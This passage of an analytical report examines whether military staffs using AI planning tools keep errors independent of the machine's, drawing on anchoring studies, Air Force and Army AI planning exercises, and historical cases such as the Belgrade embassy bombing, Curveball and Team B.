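Committing before seeing the machine's answer can preserve a person's idea or only their judgment, depending on what they commit to. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who had judged a case before seeing the AI's advice mostly kept their answer, but that answer was only a single judgment. The same is true of an officer who writes "the bridge will hold" before reading the machine's assessment. If the officer first writes a full plan that uses ferries, the commander gets an option that the machine may not have generated.

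Ideas that people form without AI can be worth having. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), people working without AI had ideas in areas that AI models, and people working with AI, rarely reached. The ideas furthest into these areas were no less original than the rest, though the study did not test whether they would have worked.

### From similar ideas to shared errors

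Nearly all of these experiments measure how similar people's ideas are, which is a poor proxy for whether those ideas would fail together. The rival plans in the river example would probably get quite different embeddings, although they all use the same bridge. Two plans with almost identical wording could fail independently if one uses the bridge and the other uses ferries. Jansson and Smith's experiments are better evidence about shared errors than many of the AI studies, because they recorded whether people copied the example's flaws.

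Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured errors by asking 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and decided whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the mistakes. The study shows which errors got past participants, but not how much better they would have done if they had read the table first, because everyone saw the suggested answer first.

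Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. An officer in a headquarters would probably notice if a summary reversed two digits of a bridge's load rating, but might well accept a correctly copied rating that applied only to wheeled vehicles. The participants also had a correct table to check against, which a staff with a faulty database would not have.

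Rejecting an answer is also easier than replacing it. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did. Accuracy barely changed, because they also left more correct figures alone. But typing in one number takes very little effort, while an officer who rejects the machine's plan may have to write a whole new one by morning.

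Beck and colleagues expected people who first saw three wrong answers to become more suspicious than people who first saw three correct ones, but they found no clear difference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. People who had expressed more sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of its errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. A headquarters could choose sceptics to check the machine's answers, but they still wouldn't be producing their own.

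These experiments differ greatly from staff planning. The participants were mostly students, volunteers and online workers, and their tasks were short. Ashkinaze and colleagues' volunteers spent less than two and a half minutes on each response, and the chatbot designers had 20 minutes. Officers have more training and often more time, and they argue with each other. These differences could help them move away from the machine's first idea, or the extra time could let them build on it further.

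The most direct evidence about shared errors comes from Fort and Sagot (2010), cited by Beck and colleagues. It found that people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic errors than people who label everything themselves. Beck and colleagues therefore warn that when checkers have all seen the same suggestions, their agreement can overstate the quality of their work.

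## Exercises in which military staffs planned beside or with AI

Several American military schools, an Air Force test unit and an Army brigade have published accounts of planning with AI tools or in parallel with them. The participants were mostly officers working on military problems, often for hours or days, so these exercises resemble the work of a headquarters more closely than the laboratory studies do. The organisers mainly wanted to find out whether AI saves time and produces usable work, and none reported how often the staff and the AI made the same mistake. Their accounts do describe what information the two sides shared, who saw whose work, and which errors somebody noticed, which gives some idea of whether a human plan would have succeeded where the AI's failed.

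### The same briefing for people and software

The Air Force tests planning software in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For the third, in Las Vegas in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built AI tools, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem as the tools. These included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

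*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48% of their options counted as viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard. Henley does not give the other tools' scores.

According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the human planners and the AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Its contents ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets listing missiles and jammers and each one's probability of defeating a given target.

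Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several caveats about the comparison. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour under pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The vendor of the 97% tool had prepared the data for its software, as Richards and Arrington also note. Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

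These caveats also affect what the experiment can show about independence. Many of the human failures seem to have come from overload and forgetting, which do not affect software, so the two sides' errors in the experiment may have been fairly independent. That would help a commander little, because the human plans failed about half the time. With more time and familiar problems, the staff would forget less, and a larger share of their remaining errors would come from the briefing. If a spreadsheet overstated a jammer's chance of success, both the software and a rested, well-trained planner would use the wrong number, and evaluators who relied on the same spreadsheet would pass both plans.

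The published rates leave the overlap almost completely open. Suppose that a human plan fails 52% of the time and the best tool's plan fails 3% of the time. (This simplifies matters, since the 48% refers to options and not to problems.) The rates are then consistent with all of the following:

| How the failures coincide | Both plans fail | Staff's plan fails, given that the machine's plan fails | Error correlation |
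|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | -0.18 |
| As often as independence predicts | 1.6% | 52% | 0 |
| Whenever the machine's plan fails | 3% | 100% | 0.17 |

In the last row, the human plan gives no protection against the machine's errors, yet the error correlation is only 0.17 because the staff's plan also often fails when the machine's plan works. A headquarters that calculated only the correlation could mistake this for near-independence. To show which row applied, the Air Force would have had to record which plans failed on each problem and publish how often they failed together.

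The second sprint, in July 2025, had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the project, said some of the machine's plans would not have worked and the errors were subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

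The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive and put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true, since people make subtle errors too. But equal error rates don't show whether people and the software make the same errors.

A long list of options can also be misleading if many of them share a fault. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), a single correction to one vendor's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. So one fault accounted for about two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations, and asking the same tool for more options would have repeated it. Two of the vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about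 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem, and any number of those could share a fault.

The staff had also shaped the tools. Developers first watched crews of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, work without AI. They then built the tools with battle managers sitting beside them. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the sessions "helped basically teach the vendors to speak the language". If developers learn from a crew which factors matter, their tool will tend to leave out factors the crew overlooks.

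Working with capabilities from other services had the opposite effect on some participants. The scenario included Navy destroyers, Army missile batteries and satellites as well as aircraft. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when something needed investigating, he automatically thought of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He saw the purpose of such tools as suggesting options that operators would not have thought of. His account is some evidence that people and tools can produce different options, but not that they make different errors.

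In a later sprint, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed both the baseline runs and the runs with vendors' tools, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The article reports no comparison of errors, but if both kinds of run used the same problems, the laboratory may already have the data to measure coincident errors.

### Scoring a machine by its likeness to the staff

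The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, has come closest to having people and machines frame the same problem separately. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14 students carried out mission analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two other students prepared a parallel briefing with AI agents they built on Vantage, a Palantir platform. The group of 14 took about five hours, and the pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents.

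Both sides used the same order, annexes, commander's guidance and Army manuals. On the AI side, one agent read all of this and listed the tasks, constraints, facts, assumptions and risks. Another handled intelligence, and a third combined their results into a problem statement and a mission statement. A fourth agent then made the slides without access to the original documents, so it could not restore anything the earlier agents might have left out.

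Weist and Kepley scored the AI briefing on how closely it matched the human one, with 100% meaning an exact match. It scored 60% overall and 90% without the slides that depended heavily on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. They do not explain how they calculated these percentages. They concluded that AI could produce usable mission analysis, especially in text, and that its analysis was in places clearer than the students'.

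Likeness is a reasonable measure for judging whether a machine can replace some staff labour, but it cannot measure shared error, and sometimes such error raises the score. Suppose the students and the agents both copy a bridge's false load rating into their lists of facts. The entries match, so the score goes up. If the agents instead list the rating as an assumption to be checked, the score goes down, although the AI briefing is now the better one. Weist and Kepley praise the agents for bringing hidden assumptions to light, but doing so would lower a strict equivalence score.

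So two briefings could score 90% whether both were excellent or both contained the same serious mistake. The lower figure of 60% isn't evidence of independence either, because the missing graphics account for most of the difference. To measure coincident error, instructors who knew the scenario would have had to mark each briefing against the correct answers and compare the mistakes.

The AI briefing lacked some content, including risk assessments. Weist and Kepley traced these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions. Such omissions are easy to notice only if the human briefing includes the missing content.

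An earlier exercise at the same college gives better evidence that people and AI can catch each other's errors. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Williams, Joyce and colleagues, 2026) describes a wargame held in November 2025. Two groups of 16 students spent three days drafting courses of action for a fictional campaign in the Indo-Pacific, then played them out with an AI agent that calculated each turn's results. The two groups completed nine turns in less than three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two.

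In the sixth turn, the agent identified a serious fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supply had missed. The officers also corrected the agent repeatedly. For example, when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, they made the enemy more lethal. Each side therefore made at least one error that the other did not. Williams and colleagues, who are instructors and students at the college, did not count such cases, and their account would not include any error that both sides missed.

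The officers and the agent caught errors in how the data was used, not in the data itself. The agent found a fuel shortage that busy officers had overlooked, but the shortage followed from consumption rates already in the scenario. The officers checked the agent's battle results using tables of missile kill probabilities built into the agent, so a wrong table would have produced a wrong result and the check would have confirmed it.

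Repeating the calculation would not have exposed such an error either. The agent ran hundreds of random trials within each turn, and Williams and colleagues treat the nine turns as equivalent to 900 turns played by hand. Random trials show how much luck could change the result, but they all use the same probabilities. If a missile destroys its target 20% of the time but the table gives 35%, more trials will only bring the average closer to 35%.

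The AI-assisted groups also identified 40% more risks and alternative branches than the other groups, but they had played several times as many turns and so had more opportunities to find them.

### Who used the model, and when

A headquarters staff may first come to depend on an AI's framing during mission analysis, because planners seem to find AI most useful there. During the 2024–2025 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model to use in four planning exercises. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) used surveys and the vendor's usage records to study how the students used it. Students were far more likely to use the model early in planning than later, especially during mission analysis.

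Students who used the model at that stage and then wrote the courses of action themselves could truthfully say that no machine had drafted their plans, but the model could have influenced the facts and limits on which all the plans were based.

Students also turned to the model more when they were working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when playing a supply or information planner. Students therefore relied on it most where they were least able to check it. If a wrong estimate of fuel needs enters the mission analysis this way, other staff members may take it for the supply planner's professional judgment.

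In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and felt less need for the model. Those who used it often found its answers redundant. Chapa and Cantu suggest that language models do better on general than on specialised knowledge, and so add little to what an expert already knows.

A redundant answer suggests that the AI and the expert know much the same things, which is the case of high overlap in the model by Amin and colleagues. But the surveys recorded only that students found the answers redundant, not whether the answers were right. An expert who had learned the same outdated rule as the AI would probably feel just as reassured.

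These results also suggest that staffing affects independence, because experienced officers can contradict the AI. A headquarters that uses AI to fill gaps in its staff loses some of this protection in the areas where it lacks expertise. The evidence is thin, since Chapa and Cantu rely partly on students' self-reports and did not compare plans students made with the model to plans made without it.

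The students often asked each other for help instead of the model. Chapa and Cantu see this as a reason to redesign planning teams, with prompt templates and set points at which the team must bring in the model's output. They want planners to compare their own analysis with the model's, which could catch oversights such as the missing fuel. But the redesign would also make staffs less independent of the model. When officers settle a question among themselves, they draw on experience that has not passed through the model. Officers who use the same templates will also ask the model the same questions and presumably get similar answers. The loss of independence depends largely on whether officers write their own analysis before they see the model's, which Chapa and Cantu do not require.

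### Courses of action that officers built by hand

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took the division of labour further at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army units rehearse for combat. Its officers used AI for much of the paperwork but drafted the courses of action themselves. In an article for the Modern War Institute, three captains on the staff, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, describe the process and argue that humans stayed in charge throughout.

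When the division's order arrived, the brigade staff gave it to an AI tool, which listed the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. A second tool drafted the mission analysis. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer then stood at a map and worked out the courses of action without asking the AI for any. The plans officer talked through the resulting concept for twenty minutes, and another tool turned the transcript into a draft order within half an hour. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

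The captains base their case on Army doctrine, in which the commander frames the problem, decides what risk to accept and chooses the main effort, while the staff does the supporting work. They gave AI the tasks that involved a lot of clerical labour and little conceptual judgment. Officers still had to validate the essential tasks, judge the assumptions and assess the risks. The captains argue that AI increased the human contribution, because officers spent the hours it saved on paperwork thinking about the fight.

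The captains can also point to errors that validation caught. The AI tools produced wrong unit names, reversed the order of phase lines (lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented names for other map markings and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs found these errors because, according to Lajeunesse and colleagues, they refused to treat AI output as validated. This deserves some weight, because the officers knew that the tools made mistakes, checked the output and did not ask a machine which plan to choose.

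But listing tasks and constraints is only partly clerical. The tool listed implied tasks as well as specified ones. An implied task is one the order does not state but the unit must carry out to succeed, such as clearing a minefield on the way to an objective. Identifying it requires understanding the operation. Deciding which sentences in a long order count as constraints also takes judgment, and the resulting list determines which plans the officers at the map will treat as possible.

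The errors that the section chiefs caught were also relatively easy to find. An officer can check a unit name against the original order or measure a route on the map. But to notice that the tool has left out a constraint, someone has to read the whole order without relying on the extract, and Lajeunesse and colleagues do not report whether anyone did. They write that the tool was less error-prone than manual scanning but give no figures, and their list of errors cannot include any that nobody caught.

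A draft also changes how its readers think. The captains observe that a staff that has a structured draft a few hours into planning "behaves fundamentally differently" from one that has empty paragraphs. They mean this as a benefit, and under a deadline it probably is, but it is also what one would expect from the experiments on anchoring.

In the river crossing, the section chiefs could check an extract that lacks the inspection note and find every item in it correct. The officers could then draw up three imaginative plans by hand, all of which use the bridge. Validation would have kept the machine from choosing the plan, but the officers' errors would still not have been independent of the machine's.

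The officers at the map had some information that did not depend on the AI. They could see the terrain for themselves and knew from experience what troops can do. A commander who had read the division's order closely might have noticed a missing constraint. Human drafting therefore helps protect against errors that these sources can reveal, but less against errors in facts that only the AI-processed material contained.

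An intelligence bot in the same brigade processed about 25,000 battlefield reports to help the staff understand their surroundings, according to DefenseScoop. An officer who spent one minute on each report would need more than 400 hours to read them all. At best, the staff can check a summary of that many reports against a sample or notice when it looks implausible. The brigade had also given its models Army doctrine, so the models and the officers shared that source as well.

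One of the brigade's uses of AI seems to create less dependence. The executive officer used a tool to generate difficult questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the supporting fire if the main attack broke through half an hour early. The officers then had to work out the answers. The tool might omit an important question, but it did not supply a solution that could anchor them.

It is also unclear how long officers will keep building courses of action by hand. The captains present the practice as the correct relationship under doctrine. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a more practical reason in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). He said language models don't really understand three-dimensional space and so are not good at developing courses of action. If this weakness is the main reason for keeping AI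 out, better software will remove that reason. The students at Fort Leavenworth had already partly worked around the problem by giving their agent a map with a labelled grid.

The Army is also testing COA-GPT, a platform intended for this task. It was part of a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes the platform's aim as cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds.

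In a May 2026 experiment, the Air Force linked AI tools for framing and planning. One tool identified and categorised whatever appeared in the incoming data, a second matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and a third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that different companies built the three tools in each simulation. This was not a safeguard against framing errors, because the tools worked in sequence and did not check each other. If the first tool misidentified a fishing boat as a warship, the other two would plan an attack on it.

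Captain Adam Sochia, one of the air battle managers, said the team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, or about ten minutes per task. If a headquarters uses the saved time to complete more tasks, its officers will have little time for their own analysis.

### A machine's flawed plan and a shared omission

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports two exercises at the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, whose students are more senior officers. These exercises came closer than the others to showing a shared mistake. Both used Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in at least the second exercise.

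In that exercise, on July 18, 2025, officers on a course for theatre-level staffs played a wargame set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of what they had seen in an earlier game. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

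Here the staff clearly took on the machine's error. However, the team did not have a separate plan, so the episode cannot show whether officers working alone would have made the same mistake. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how an unaided team handled the same problem, and people can also overlook resource limits when they plan without AI. The episode does show that a team can adopt a flawed machine plan and keep it after the flaw has become visible. The players found the flaw by playing, but a real headquarters might not find it until the operation had begun.

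The other exercise, on July 1, concerned a cyber-attack by China. Students training as Army strategists had to propose a U.S. response, and their final policy was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. But neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, which did not appear in the scenario. The lead facilitator noticed this and said students had been overlooking Taiwan since it dropped out of the news.

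This is the clearest example in these exercises of a possible shared blind spot. A commander who compared the two proposals would have seen a real choice between a harsher and a milder response, but would not have been prompted to ask what either might mean for Taiwan. It took someone who had watched earlier classes and knew what their proposals used to contain to raise that question.

Calling the omission an error relies on the facilitator's judgment, since the exercise did not run long enough to show whether Taiwan would affect the outcome. The cause of the omission is also uncertain. The facilitator's remark suggests that students would have left Taiwan out even without AI. The AI may have left it out because its account of the situation came from the same scenario, in which case the students and the AI did not make the omission independently. Or the AI might have included Taiwan if someone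 had asked which regional interests were missing.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential", and two episodes are too few to show how often either kind of mistake occurs. They nonetheless draw much broader conclusions, arguing that command requires abductive reasoning, by which they mean drawing conclusions about situations without precedent. They write that generative AI cannot do this because its design limits it to patterns in earlier data, and that no amount of prompting can overcome that limit.

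The Taiwan exercise does not support such a strong claim. Writing about conflict between the United States and China has discussed Taiwan for decades, so a system that relied entirely on familiar patterns would be expected to mention it. The system's omission looks more like a narrow reading of the scenario than an inability to handle something new. The students also left Taiwan out, so the omission alone does not show an inability to reason abductively.

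Wilcox and Metcalf also base their case on technical weaknesses that were partly specific to Donovan. In a May 2025 wargame, Donovan guessed at travel times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and could not recall earlier work without careful management. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) explain in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that Donovan did not get better because the programme that paid for the licences could not fund improvements.

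Other tools had overcome some of these weaknesses within months. In the Air Force's September experiment, AI tools accounted for fuel, time and routes when generating courses of action. In November, the agent at Fort Leavenworth tracked fuel consumption closely enough to find a shortage that officers had missed. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has already advanced. Their claims about what AI cannot do are therefore a poor guide to the systems headquarters are now adopting.

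Their observations about people may remain relevant for longer. Officers can become attached to a capable planner's proposal as easily as to a weak one's, and they may have less reason to question it if the planner's earlier plans worked. A better model might have raised Taiwan unprompted, but if it learns about the problem from the same scenario as the staff, it still starts with the same omission.

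## Historical cases of second opinions built on shared evidence

Investigators of real failures can sometimes trace a shared mistake more closely than the organisers of these exercises did, because they already know the right answer and can question the people who missed it. Long before AI planners existed, governments tried to guard against error with separate databases, additional reports, outside experts and a unit whose job was to disagree. Official inquiries, testimony and declassified documents show how much these checks had in common with the work they were checking.

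### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the war effort. The CIA had proposed the target, and its director explained the mistake to a U.S. House committee in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999).

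The CIA knew the street address of the target agency's headquarters, but the bomber needed coordinates. The officers who prepared the target consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997. None marked the headquarters, and none showed the embassy at its current site. One officer estimated the headquarters' position using techniques the US military teaches for locating distant points on land. These give only an approximate location, and the officer chose the wrong building.

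The target then came up at three CIA meetings, but nobody explained or asked how the officer had located the building, and the mistake "took on the mantle of fact". Reviewers at the military's European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed that the location was right because the file contained no warning about it. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what a mapping analyst had entered in a database. This check, which Tenet called a "circular process", could expose a typing error but could not show that the building was the wrong one.

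The search for embassies, hospitals and schools near the target was a better check, because it did not depend on how the officer had found the building. It would have exposed the mistake if the databases had listed the embassy at its current address, but every database that included the embassy still listed it at the site it had left in 1996, four miles away. Tenet explained that the databases exist to catalogue targets, so the staff who maintain them pay little attention to places that nobody intends to bomb.

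The bombing therefore required both a bad estimate of a position and an outdated database entry for an embassy, and these mistakes had separate origins. Consulting several databases instead of one did not protect against either mistake, because none of the databases recorded the embassy's move.

American officials had visited the embassy at its new site, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 report on another subject gave the address. Nobody consulted these officials or employees during the review. Tenet argued that those involved "were not looking for" the embassy, and that nobody preparing this target would reasonably have asked where it was. That defence is fair to the individuals, but it also shows how framing can defeat a review. The reviewers were asking whether the procurement headquarters was a proper target, so they had no reason to ask what else the building might be.

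An intelligence officer who had no part in preparing the target nearly stopped the strike. The officer heard about the target by chance and remembered seeing a few years earlier that the headquarters was a block away from the chosen building. On May 4 the officer telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening found information that supported the doubt, but left for a training course without managing to pass it on. When the officer returned on May 7 and reached Naples again, the aircraft was on its way. The people in Naples recalled understanding that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

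The CIA's inspector general found that the officer's concerns went unheeded, according to The New York Times. The committee's chairman, Porter Goss, thought it was simple miscommunication. Either way, the challenge came from someone outside the review who happened to have information from another source. The officer never suspected that the building was an embassy, but knowing that it was the wrong building would have been enough.

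Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, gave the Pentagon's account in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia* (1999). He testified that the senior officers who approved targets did not normally question their locations, but would have questioned this one if the file had mentioned the method used to determine it. One possible remedy was to describe the method in every target file. This would take little work, and in the river example the commander would still see the note about the old survey.

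Many Chinese officials suspected that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose. Tenet said the investigation had found no one who knowingly targeted it. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, had already explained the bombing to the Chinese government on behalf of the State Department, using information that the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department had compiled. The agreement between Pickering, Tenet and Hamre is therefore not independent confirmation, although admitting so many errors makes their account more credible.

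### Curveball and Iraq's biological weapons

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council the same thing shortly before the 2003 invasion. According to the National Security Archive, the Senate Intelligence Committee and a presidential commission, the Silberman-Robb Commission, both later traced Powell's claim mainly to a single source, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* quotes the commission's finding that the estimate's conclusion rested "almost exclusively" on his information.

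American officers could not question Curveball directly. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed the results to the Pentagon's human intelligence service. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon service sent out almost 100 reports in which Curveball described mobile biological weapons factories. If he was lying, all of these reports were false, but a reader who kept seeing the factories in new reports could easily feel that evidence was accumulating.

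The agencies' wording became more certain while their main source stayed the same. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 a CIA assessment judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. A year later the estimate stated that Iraq "has" biological weapons. Iraq's failure to account for its old stockpiles also contributed to the change, but the information about mobile factories mattered most.

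Analysts believed three other people had confirmed Curveball's story, each in a single report. This seemed valuable because if four independent sources each have a 30% chance of being fabricators, the chance that all four are fabricators is less than 1%.

None of the three sources provided that protection. One recanted after the invasion. Another was connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein, and both the CIA and a foreign service had judged this source a fabricator before the estimate appeared. The Pentagon's intelligence service issued a warning in May 2002 but did not withdraw the report. Analysts were using it again by July, and it went into the October estimate. The commission found problems with the remaining source too. The sources' errors could be related even if none of them copied Curveball, because exiles and asylum seekers who talk to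 Western intelligence services may all benefit from saying what those services want to hear.

Curveball's reports passed through several organisations, but none established whether he had seen what he described. The Pentagon's service considered itself a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts, an attitude that the Senate committee called a "serious lapse". The analysts checked whether the story was detailed, technically feasible and consistent with earlier intelligence, but a well-informed liar could pass all of those tests.

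There were also early warnings. An American who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none, and that he appeared hungover. In April 2002 a second foreign service, which also received Curveball's reports, told the CIA that it believed much of what he said but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. It still officially supported his reporting. A reader could have taken the two services' support as two confirmations, though both relied on Curveball. The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies what it knew about the difficulties of handling him, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the doubts never reached Powell.

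The best independent evidence was a satellite image showing a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile factories took in and out of one site. The analysts set this aside, and some speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. Iraq had deceived weapons inspectors before, so the idea was not absurd. But if analysts can explain any contrary image as deception, images can't serve as an independent check on the source.

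The circularity continued after the invasion. American-led forces found two suspicious trailers, and officials showed photographs of them to Curveball, who said some components resembled those in the factories he had described. The CIA presented the trailers as evidence of a hidden weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. It found no evidence that Iraq had mobile weapons factories. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

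To spot such repetition, a headquarters would need each report to identify its original source in some way, but intelligence services often conceal sources to protect them.

### Team B and the same evidence read differently

People who share evidence do not always agree. In 1976 a group of outside experts, Team B, reviewed American intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces and reached much more alarming conclusions than the government's own analysts.

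The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers that thought the official estimates were weak. William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused. *Team B* quotes him as finding it hard "to envisage how an ad hoc independent group" could prepare a better assessment. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to try it. According to Fandom's *Team B*, 16 outside experts studied the same highly classified data as the official analysts. They worked in three panels, on Soviet air defences, on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and on Soviet strategic policy and objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard professor, led the third panel, which became the best known.

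That panel's report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), accused the official analysts of underestimating Soviet ambitions. The historian Raymond Garthoff compared the declassified record with later knowledge of the Soviet Union and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms "proved to be wrong", and that the team had wrongly "corrected" the official estimate on several important points. The panel also described the Soviet economy as large and growing, and expected it to pay for a very rapid military expansion.

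The two sides could disagree so widely because the evidence did not settle the question. Satellite images showed how many missile silos the Soviets had, but not what Soviet leaders intended. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective study, observes that virtually all of the analytic effort went to Soviet capabilities. Analysts constantly made judgments about intentions, but they assumed them more often than they stated them. When the same data fit several accounts of what Soviet leaders wanted, readers chose between them according to their prior beliefs. Paul Warnke, an arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought that outsiders might usefully evaluate Soviet weapons, but that the "impracticality" of an independent analysis of Soviet objectives should have been obvious from the start.

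The choice of people made this worse. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* found that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of the range of opinion. Such a panel can still point out good arguments, but its verdict gives a decision-maker little information, however good its members are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the panel would declare the threat underestimated 95% of the time if that were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Someone who began with even odds should be only 51% confident that the threat was underestimated after hearing that verdict. If the figures for a more open-minded panel were 80% and 20%, the same verdict should raise their confidence to 80%.

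Team B still has defenders, and they have a case. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a declassified CIA review, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" and said that the panel's assessment lacked documentation. But it supported much of the criticism, and considered Team B's main complaint, that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking, "close to the mark". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some faults Team B identified, such as rivalry between agencies and the habit of looking at each weapons programme in isolation, still damage American assessments of adversaries.

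This defence concerns the official analysts' methods, so it can be right even if Team B's conclusions were wrong. The analysts may well have assumed too much about Soviet intentions, as *Watching the Bear* suggests, while Team B replaced their assumptions with worse ones. The Senate committee took a similar middle position, accepting outside review as legitimate and crediting the exercise with some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It did not try to judge whose estimates were correct.

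The technical criticisms may have been more useful because technical questions leave less room for prior beliefs. Missile accuracy is hard to measure, but outsiders and insiders can at least agree on what would count as an error. The same probably applies when officers with different views draft a second plan. They might find a mistake in the machine's calculation of crossing times, but they may only add another opinion about what the enemy wants.

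As with a second plan, the disagreement could help only a reader who could tell which side was right. A president who received both assessments had no new evidence for choosing between them.

### Israel's devil's advocate before October 7

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise, after Israeli military intelligence had judged war unlikely. Military intelligence then set up a small permanent unit, Ipcha Mistabra, to argue against its prevailing assessments. It is usually called the devil's advocate unit in English.

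Fifty years later, the unit's head correctly disagreed with the prevailing assessment before Hamas invaded southern Israel on October 7, 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by Israel's Channel 12 that the officer gave four warnings that month. The officer sent written notes to senior army and government decision-makers on September 21 and 26, made the same argument in a speech at an annual intelligence conference on September 26, and repeated it the next day in a debate before the head of military intelligence.

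The warnings challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority showed signs of recovery. The argument was about Hamas's motives, and much of it could have come from a newspaper. As The Times of Israel describes them, the warnings did not mention a mass invasion, a date or the raids Hamas was rehearsing. A confrontation could have meant another round of rocket fire, for which Israel was better prepared.

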